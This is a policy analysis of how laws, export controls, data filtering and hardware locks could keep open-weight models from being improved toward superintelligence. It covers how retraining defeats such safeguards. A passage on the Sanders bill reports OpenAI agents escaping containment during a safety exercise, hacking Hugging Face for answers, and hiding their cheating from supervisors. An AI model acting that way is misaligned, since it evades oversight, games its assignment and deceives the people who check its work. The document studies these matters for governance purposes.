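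On sixteen H200s, K3 produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request and about 147 in total for 54 requests at once, or nearly 13 million a day. A leading lab, by comparison, runs thousands of agents. If a model does research only about as well as a good engineer, 54 slow copies probably won't make much progress. If it can work out on its own how to cross the threshold, 54 copies might be enough to do it.

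The cap is therefore safe only if no existing model is dangerous when someone merely runs it, because it lets a small holder run any existing model and is meant to stop only the training of a much better one. Once a model that could automate AI research had spread, any unmonitored cluster might be running it. To prevent such clusters from running a trillion-weight model, regulators would have to lower the cap to six H100s, and a holder could respond by compressing the weights further, with some loss of quality. Very patient holders don't need AI chips, since a server with enough ordinary memory can run such a model at a few words a second. Regulators would then have to monitor ordinary computers, one of the measures Barnett and colleagues thought least ready.

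The condition has arguably already failed for hacking, because GLM-5.3 is public and can build attacks. The cap was never meant to prevent that. Whether the condition still holds for superintelligence depends on how good today's open models are at AI research, which nobody has measured well.

### Penalties for possession or modification

A law could punish people for keeping a listed model or only for modifying it. Possession is easier to prove, because investigators need only find the file. But a ban on possession would make many ordinary users criminals as soon as it took effect, including companies that had lawfully built products on the model. The comparison with child abuse images fails here, because a near-threshold model would have many legitimate uses.

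A ban on modification would let those users keep their copies and target the activity that matters for a ban on superintelligence. It is harder to enforce, since someone can retrain a model in private and never publish the result. Tests of a model's ancestry, or watermarks that its developer built into the weights, could show that a seized model descends from a listed one, but they wouldn't help investigators find models to seize.

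Penalties mostly deter those with something to lose, such as companies and universities with enough chips to improve a near-threshold model. These organizations have lawyers, and employees who might report them. Criminal penalties would do much less to deter an anonymous individual and almost nothing to deter a foreign government.

US courts might strike down such a law. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but still recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. A limit on large training runs may be easier to defend than a penalty for possessing a file, because it regulates what people do with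 computers.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Because released weights are hard to police, some researchers try to make them safer before release. The most successful method so far is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged documents containing terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of those in the main stage of training. Another filter used a small classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions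 about potentially dangerous biology. This lack of knowledge largely persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood.

Filtering has known weaknesses. When the researchers gave a filtered model a document containing the answer, the model used it. A second safeguard helped with that, but none of their defences withstood supplied documents combined with further training. Filtering seems to work for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues say 10,000 training steps is "not a very large amount", and their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. They suspect good training data would be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing time, since the dataset and tests they relied on cost over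 $200,000 to make.

Results have also varied between developers. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, and that companies publish too little about their filters for anyone to say why. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) says the main difficulty is labelling huge datasets. It studies an alternative in which training steers the unwanted knowledge into a particular group of weights, which the developer then removes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens rather than whole documents. Token-level filtering made it easier to teach a model to refuse dangerous questions, but it doesn't give developers fine control over several forbidden subjects at once.

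The newest method adds active suppression. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of up to about a billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out medical documents, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical text the model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one:

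- At 113 million weights, suppression tripled the number compared with filtering alone.
- At a billion weights, it raised the number twentyfold, from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens.

General ability declined little, though the models got worse at biology, which is close to medicine. The advantage grew with size, which is encouraging because the largest open models are more than a thousand times bigger. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the model's original training data. With longer retraining, the suppressed model also lost its advantage over token-level filtering on medical questions.

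Filtering alone withstood 300 million tokens of further training in O'Brien and colleagues' study but failed after 100,000 in Glarou and Jaggi's. The studies used different models, subjects and measures. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialist questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it could predict medical text in general. Broad skill in a subject may return much faster than particular facts.

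Methods that developers apply after the main training are weaker. Their inventors often report that a model resists thousands of examples of harmful retraining. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods hold for only several hundred steps of retraining when other researchers attack them. The sturdier ones also tend to damage the model's general knowledge. Reported results are hard to compare because researchers all choose their own attacks and measures, according to *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Casper and colleagues doubt that even resistance to thousands of steps would be a serious barrier, since overcoming it might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

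### Whether this could stop a general gain in ability

All these methods require a developer to name the dangerous subject in advance, but the concern behind a ban on superintelligence is a model getting better at everything. A developer can remove virology without ruining the model because few training documents teach it. But nearly all training documents help teach reasoning and planning, and a model without those skills would not be near the threshold.

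A developer could try a narrower filter that removes only research on AI itself from the training data. The resulting model might be worse at finding its own improvements, which would help a little. But anyone with the weights could give it the missing papers, which is how filtering failed in biology. AI research also consists largely of programming and mathematics, which customers want. Casper and colleagues list separating such entangled abilities as an open problem, with attack and defence in hacking as their example. People can also do the research themselves. Nous and Nvidia improved Llama with methods that had spread after its release, and it made no difference whether Llama's training data covered them.

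Models that resist all further training would come closer to meeting the needs of a ban, but nobody has built one. Such models would also be less useful to companies, which want open weights largely because they can adapt them. Current safeguards offer very little resistance compared with the amount of training a ban would have to prevent. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took roughly 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, while the draft treaty would allow up to 10^23 FLOP in an approved post-training run, about 8,000 times as much. Larger models would cost more to retrain, but the difference would matter little to a holder prepared to spend millions on crossing the threshold. These safeguards are better suited to slowing down someone with little money or skill who wants a particular piece of dangerous knowledge.

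### Models that run only on certain hardware

A hardware lock works regardless of what a model is used for. If a stolen or leaked model won't run on unauthorised chips, a holder who has only those chips can't use it at all and will find it much harder to improve.

Clifford and Saravanan (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, showed that they could tie a model to features of a particular chip, such as how long it takes to do certain calculations, with almost no loss of speed. Their aim was to make unauthorised use inconvenient rather than impossible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stronger measure, in which chips would encrypt a model's weights during training and only authorised chips could decrypt them. This would hinder thieves and prevent a developer from publishing usable weights without permission, but it wouldn't stop the developer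 from misusing the model internally.

According to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), adapting a software-locked model to a new task often breaks the lock. The paper proposes a design that survives such updates. It also warns that secure hardware protects a model only while the model stays on it, so a single unencrypted copy defeats that protection.

Secure hardware may also be too slow for near-threshold models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that existing hardware can protect weights, but concedes that most secure systems still run on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. One of its examples is a model with 1.5 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has nearly 2,000 times as many. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locks to be useful in niche applications at best, partly because small developers may be unable to afford the special equipment. They also doubt the value of keeping part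 of a model on the developer's server, because attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small.

The most drastic option is to build the model into the chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from the company Taalas that store a model's weights permanently in the silicon and produce about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as ordinary AI chips. Today such a model soon goes out of date, but it might stay among the best for years under a ban that froze the frontier just below the threshold. A hospital or a small country could then own a near-threshold model that no supplier could switch off and whose weights the owner could not change. A model with trillions of weights would probably need many such chips, and owners could still distil it. The developer and the chip factory would have the original file and would have to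 guard it for as long as the ban lasted.

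## How bills and export rules would draw the line

A law on releasing or guarding near-threshold models first has to identify them. Senator Sanders compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons, and Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that his bill's penalties are on a par with those for developing such weapons illegally. Nuclear inspectors can measure the precursors to a weapon. For example, they call uranium highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235. There is no comparable way to measure how far a model is from superintelligence, so legislators rely on substitutes, such as how much computation went into a model, what it can already do, or how easily someone could improve it, and these cover quite different sets of models.

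### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their summary defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers any system that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", an ability to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks". The other covers any system that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

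Accounts of the bill as introduced give a narrower first definition than the summary does. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), also uses "exceeds" rather than "matches". A system that only equals human performance would be illegal under the summary's wording but legal under the narrower definition, where it would probably be the clearest example of a near-threshold model.

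The choice also affects whether the ban would apply to models already on the market, as the magazine Reason has argued it would. Today's best models beat most people at programming and mathematics, which may already count as "a broad range" of tasks. The claim that they beat people at most tasks is harder to defend, because expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote for Kapoor and colleagues. Reason's objection is therefore stronger against the summary than against the bill that Stan describes.

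The phrase "can easily be modified" is the part of the summary that applies most directly to near-threshold models. One weakness is that "easily" has no fixed meaning. Stripping the safeguards from a Llama 2 model took less than $200 of computing, while OpenAI's researchers assumed a seven-figure budget when they tried to make gpt-oss more dangerous. A regulator could fix this by setting a budget and hiring a team to see what it can achieve with that amount.

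The second weakness is harder to fix, because the answer changes after the test. Let *c* be a model's score today, *u* the most that permitted modifications could add while the ban lasts, and *T* the score at which the ban applies. The model is near-threshold if

*c* + *u* ≥ *T*

Nobody knows *u* in advance. After Nous Research's first attempt to improve Llama 3.1 405B, a regulator might have allowed for a gain of two points on science questions. The regulator would then have approved a model that Nvidia improved by more than 30 points within a year. Allowing for 33 points would have been right for Llama, but it would also have restricted every other model with a similar score, even if nobody could improve it much.

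Under the summary's wording, a model could therefore be legal when its developer published it and legally count as superintelligence two years later because somebody else found a better training method. The developer would have done nothing new and could not recall the copies. Violators face up to 20 years in prison, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid.

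### "Superintelligence precursor characteristics"

Casar has also described a test based on what a model can already do. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he highlighted a ban on systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

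Some existing models have at least one of these traits. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders's announcement cited the attack on Hugging Face. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They were deceptive in the ordinary sense of the word, because they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their human supervisors' instructions.

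The list also covers models that have little to do with superintelligence. A specialised biology model might help to design a weapon but be useless at everything else. "Modify its own functions" could mean anything from an agent editing its own notes to a model retraining its own weights, and only retraining comes close to the self-improvement that supporters of a ban fear.

How much the list's breadth matters depends on what happens when a model shows one of the traits, and descriptions of the bill differ. Roll Call describes a ban. Stan says the bill's section-by-section summary lists a model's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. Under Sanders and Casar's own summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. A broad list does little harm if it is only used to choose which models the agency examines, but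 it would outlaw much of today's industry if showing one of the traits is itself a crime. The milder version makes more sense, but a developer can't remove a capability from copies that other people have already downloaded.

### Publication, existing copies and the pause

The sponsors' summary does not mention weights. It describes a ban on any effort to "develop or deploy" superintelligence. Publishing a model's weights arguably counts as deploying it, but a developer could reply that it had only shared a file and that somebody else ran it. The summary includes no standard for guarding weights against theft and no rule for copies already in circulation, although the agency is supposed to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". The agency could do that in a company's data centre, but not for a published model that a later discovery had brought within the definition.

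The bill's pause on advanced AI instead uses a computation threshold. Stan reports that it covers systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, the threshold European law also uses. The pause would start at once and last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call adds that developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public deployment.

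A computing threshold is much easier to apply than a word like "easily", but it separates existing open models poorly by capability. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the threshold. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, are below it, although an updated R1 beat a reasoning model built on Llama.

The rule's effect also depends on how the department counts further training. If it adds new operations to those already used to train the model, someone with R1 could add almost 6 × 10^24 before reaching the line, about 60 times what MIRI's draft treaty would allow in a post-training run. Even light fine-tuning of Llama, which is already over the line, might count as advanced development. If the department counts only new operations, anyone could add just under 10^25 to any downloaded model, however capable it already was.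 Counting the total is safer for a ban but would burden thousands of harmless users, so the rule would need a separate, lower limit for additional training, as the MIRI draft has.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had used almost the same phrase a year earlier in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill's text defines superintelligence as AI that exhibits, "or can easily be modified to exhibit", three characteristics: long autonomous work towards broad goals, human-level performance in most domains, and a potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Requiring all three makes this definition much narrower than Casar's.

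The phrase also matters less in the earlier bill, where superintelligence is one of the things a Department of Energy testing programme would study. According to Congress.wiki, which reproduces the bill, the programme would develop options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. Within 360 days of the law's enactment, the department would recommend a permanent system of oversight. Sanders and Casar use similar words in a criminal prohibition, where vagueness matters much more because the wording could determine who goes to prison.

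The duties on developers depend on computation alone. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gives the threshold as more than 10^26 operations and says the sponsors deliberately set it high enough to cover only frontier models. None of the three open models discussed above would be covered. The threshold also weakens every year. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold annually, as Scher and colleagues assume, a developer in December 2026 could use about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26 when the senators introduced their bill in September 2025, and would not have to enter the programme.

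The bill counts open release as deployment, which is its best feature for anyone worried about open weights. A developer could not argue that publishing a file differs from offering a service. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill because developers would have to disclose essentially everything about a system and how they made it before deploying it. They would not need the government's consent to deploy, however. Officials would learn about a near-threshold model before its weights became public, but would need another law to keep them private.

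Disclosure creates a security risk that MIRI does not mention in its praise. If the department holds detailed information about every frontier model, a foreign intelligence service has one more place to steal it from, and that place would hold the methods of all the leading companies.

### The December 2026 bills

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It doesn't ban superintelligence, but it would give the government more control over near-threshold models than Hawley and Blumenthal proposed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two other new bills. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

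- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime, which would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
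- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

By this account, MONITOR would license publication in the strict sense, whereas SAFE would give the government a power to block it. If the government does nothing, a developer who needs a licence has to wait, while one subject only to a power to block may go ahead. This difference hardly matters for a hosted service, because officials who object a week late can still have it switched off. It matters for published weights, because an objection that comes a week late is as bad as none. SAFE's mandatory tests would bring it closer to a licence in practice, provided that a developer may not publish until the evaluators have finished.

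Neither Hashim and colleagues nor the sponsors say how SAFE would treat open weights. Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which introduced an outline of the bill in November. That power suits a model that is breaking into computers, but it is poorly suited to a near-threshold model, which may behave well until someone improves it. The danger then becomes immediate only when it is too late to stop publication.

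Two other parts of SAFE would do more. Testing before *internal* deployment would let the government find out about a near-threshold model months before the public did, while its developer still had the only copy. Officials could also require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep people meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Such a rule regulates what a company does with a model, so officials don't have to decide whether the model is near-threshold. But it works only on companies the government can inspect, and somebody with a downloaded copy could ignore it.

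SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer that hosts its model could limit its exposure by monitoring it, but one that publishes the weights could not. If liability extended to models that strangers had modified, few American companies would publish a capable one, and the bill would restrict open release without mentioning it. By contrast, *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), from the conservative Manhattan Institute, calls for a safe harbor for open weights, which usually means protection from liability for people who meet set conditions. Congress could combine the two approaches by protecting developers of models that pass a near-threshold test and leaving the rest liable.

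Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If a closed model came out on the day the law passed and open models lagged by four to seven months, an open model of the same ability would appear 11 to 14 months before most of the rules applied.

The politics have moved towards stricter rules. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September draft by Senate negotiators would have let Washington block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Cappelletti thought the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, but Democrats take control of Congress in January. Of the three bills, only SAFE has a Republican sponsor.

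### American export rules

Existing export law gives the US government some power over AI models. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration used this power to control weights directly. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in allied countries, and set security conditions for storing such weights abroad. The administration also claimed authority over some weights that foreign developers had produced with advanced American chips.

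The framework exempted published weights. Officials had concluded that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being, and American export law generally does not restrict published technology. They also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since restricting it makes little sense when anyone can download a better model.

Both exemptions are reasonable in a rule meant to preserve an American lead, but they would defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence. A developer could exempt a near-threshold model from control by publishing it. Once anyone had published one, every less capable closed model would be exempt too. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the framework and not enforce it.

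The June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models used export controls much more narrowly. When officials name particular models, they have to judge only those models and don't need to define "near-threshold". But companies can't plan around such case-by-case judgements. The order also worked only because Anthropic still controlled the weights, so the same order against Kimi K3 would have left the published copies running.

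### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process.

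The Chinese draft is nearly the reverse of the American approach. It would make at least some developers apply for a licence before releasing weights, but it doesn't restrict hosted services. The US government cut off a hosted service in June, yet its export rules don't cover published weights. The Chinese arrangement is more useful for a ban on superintelligence because it controls the release of weights, which nobody can undo. It would also apply in the country that produces most of the capable open models, as Hedlin and others note.

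The ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable, and officials may approve every application for a simplified licence. One stated aim is to prevent misuse, but the draft has no test for how close a model is to superintelligence. It would still give Chinese officials a procedure for refusing exports. Even before the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), so the ministry should at least know what is about to leave the country.

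### Four cases

The table shows how each bill or export rule would apply to four near-threshold models. The foreign open model is Chinese, and "foreign" here means foreign to the United States. The entries for the Sanders-Casar bill and SAFE are based on accounts from reporters and the bills' sponsors.

| Instrument | Closed frontier model | Open model released before the law | Foreign open model | Stolen weights |
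|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill, 2026 | Banned if "easily" modified into superintelligence; development paused from 10^25 operations | Running or improving it might be illegal; no stated rule on holding a copy | Could bind American users and hosts; diplomacy for the rest | Using them to build superintelligence is a crime; no stated duty to guard them |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Disclosure before deployment above 10^26 operations | Disclosure comes after the copies | Hard to enforce against a developer abroad | Little effect on a thief |
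| SAFE AI Act draft, 2026 | Tests before internal or external use; release can be blocked | An order could stop companies hosting it, not recall copies | No evaluators inside the developer | Evaluators might notice weak security; little effect on a thief |
| US export framework, 2025 (withdrawn) | Licence to export weights above 10^26 operations | Exempt | Exempt once published | Security conditions for weights stored abroad |
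| US order to Anthropic, 2026 | Two named models withdrawn | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| China's draft controls, 2026 | Restricted models need a licence for deployment abroad; online access is free | Exempt | Simplified licence for a new release | No effect on use inside China |

Five of the six instruments would substantially affect a closed frontier model in the United States, and the sixth would do the same for a Chinese one. They would do much less about the other three cases, which are the ones the argument for precursor controls concerns. This is partly because legislators wrote them for other purposes. Legislators also regulate whoever they can reach, and a downloaded model may have no identifiable company behind it to regulate, as a closed model does.

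The gap is easiest to close for stolen weights. A rule requiring developers to reach a given security level before training a model above some size would apply to the same few companies that these bills already cover. It would take effect before a theft, the only point at which the law has much influence. A vague definition would also do less harm in this rule than in a limit on publication. If regulators wrongly class a harmless model as near-threshold, its developer has to spend more on security but can still sell access to it.

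For models released before the law, a statute can only regulate what people do next, such as hosting a model or training it further. Such rules would need to name the models in a list, because an ordinary company can check its model against a list but can't be expected to work out whether a model it downloaded is "easily" modified into something illegal.

### Free speech

The constitutional doubts that Vagle and Thorlin raised apply most directly to a rule against publishing weights. A partial precedent comes from the 1990s, when export rules required a licence to put encryption software on the internet. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that these rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule, so the courts never settled the question.

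The government's case might be stronger for weights than for source code. Programmers read source code to learn how something works, which was a large part of the argument for protecting it, and nobody reads a trillion weights that way. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and a ban on publication would stop most of them.

Publishers of weights could raise this objection against MONITOR's licences or SAFE's power to block, but it is strongest against the blanket ban on open models that some officials have considered. It is much weaker against a duty to guard weights, because such a duty doesn't silence a company that wants to keep its weights private. Courts have been more willing to accept licensing of expression when officials must decide quickly and a judge can review a refusal. Jacobs's office promises "due process" in SAFE without giving details. A short deadline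 would leave less time to test a near-threshold model, and the tests that matter most are slow.

### How narrow a rule can be

A narrower rule than any of these would work in stages. Computation or benchmark scores would determine which models to test. Before publication, testers would try to improve each of these models within a fixed budget, using the latest methods. The regulator would then list by name the models that came too close to the threshold. Their developers could sell access but not publish the weights, and would have to keep them secure. Models that passed would face none of these restrictions. The regulator could retest listed models each year and remove from the list those that no longer needed restricting.

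Even this rule could not catch near-threshold models and little else, if its authors believe what most supporters of a ban believe. Let *p* be the chance that a given model is near-threshold, *L* the expected loss from publishing it if it is, and *d* the loss from withholding it if it is harmless. It is better to withhold the model whenever

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *d*

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is a thousand times *d*. The regulator should then withhold any model with more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being near-threshold. About 999 in every thousand restrictions on models just above that cutoff would turn out to be unnecessary. Someone who thinks *L* is only ten times *d* would withhold a model only if the chance were above 9 percent, and would restrict far fewer models unnecessarily. Much of the argument about how broadly to draft a law is therefore about how bad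 a single release would be, which better wording can't settle. Better tests would help both sides, because they would push *p* towards zero or one for most models.

### Acting alone

Careful drafting helps least with open models released abroad. An American statute can bind American hosts but can't stop a foreign developer from releasing a model. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair reply to companies that would rather regulate themselves, but it doesn't address the concern that a domestic pause wouldn't bind China.

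The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, and the sponsors list export controls among the means. The week the bill appeared, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Others in Washington wanted an agreement but not the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for something more measured. He had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between Trump and Xi. Representative Ro Khanna asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

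An agreement limited to publication would require less of either government than a joint ban on superintelligence. China would refuse export licences for the weights of models that both sides had listed, and the United States would stop exempting published weights from its own export rules. China's draft already contains most of the provisions it would need. In the United States, Congress or the Commerce Department would have to end the long-standing exemption, and the change would then have to survive legal challenges. Neither government could easily check what the other's companies were holding back, but each would notice a forbidden release within hours because published models are visible to everyone.
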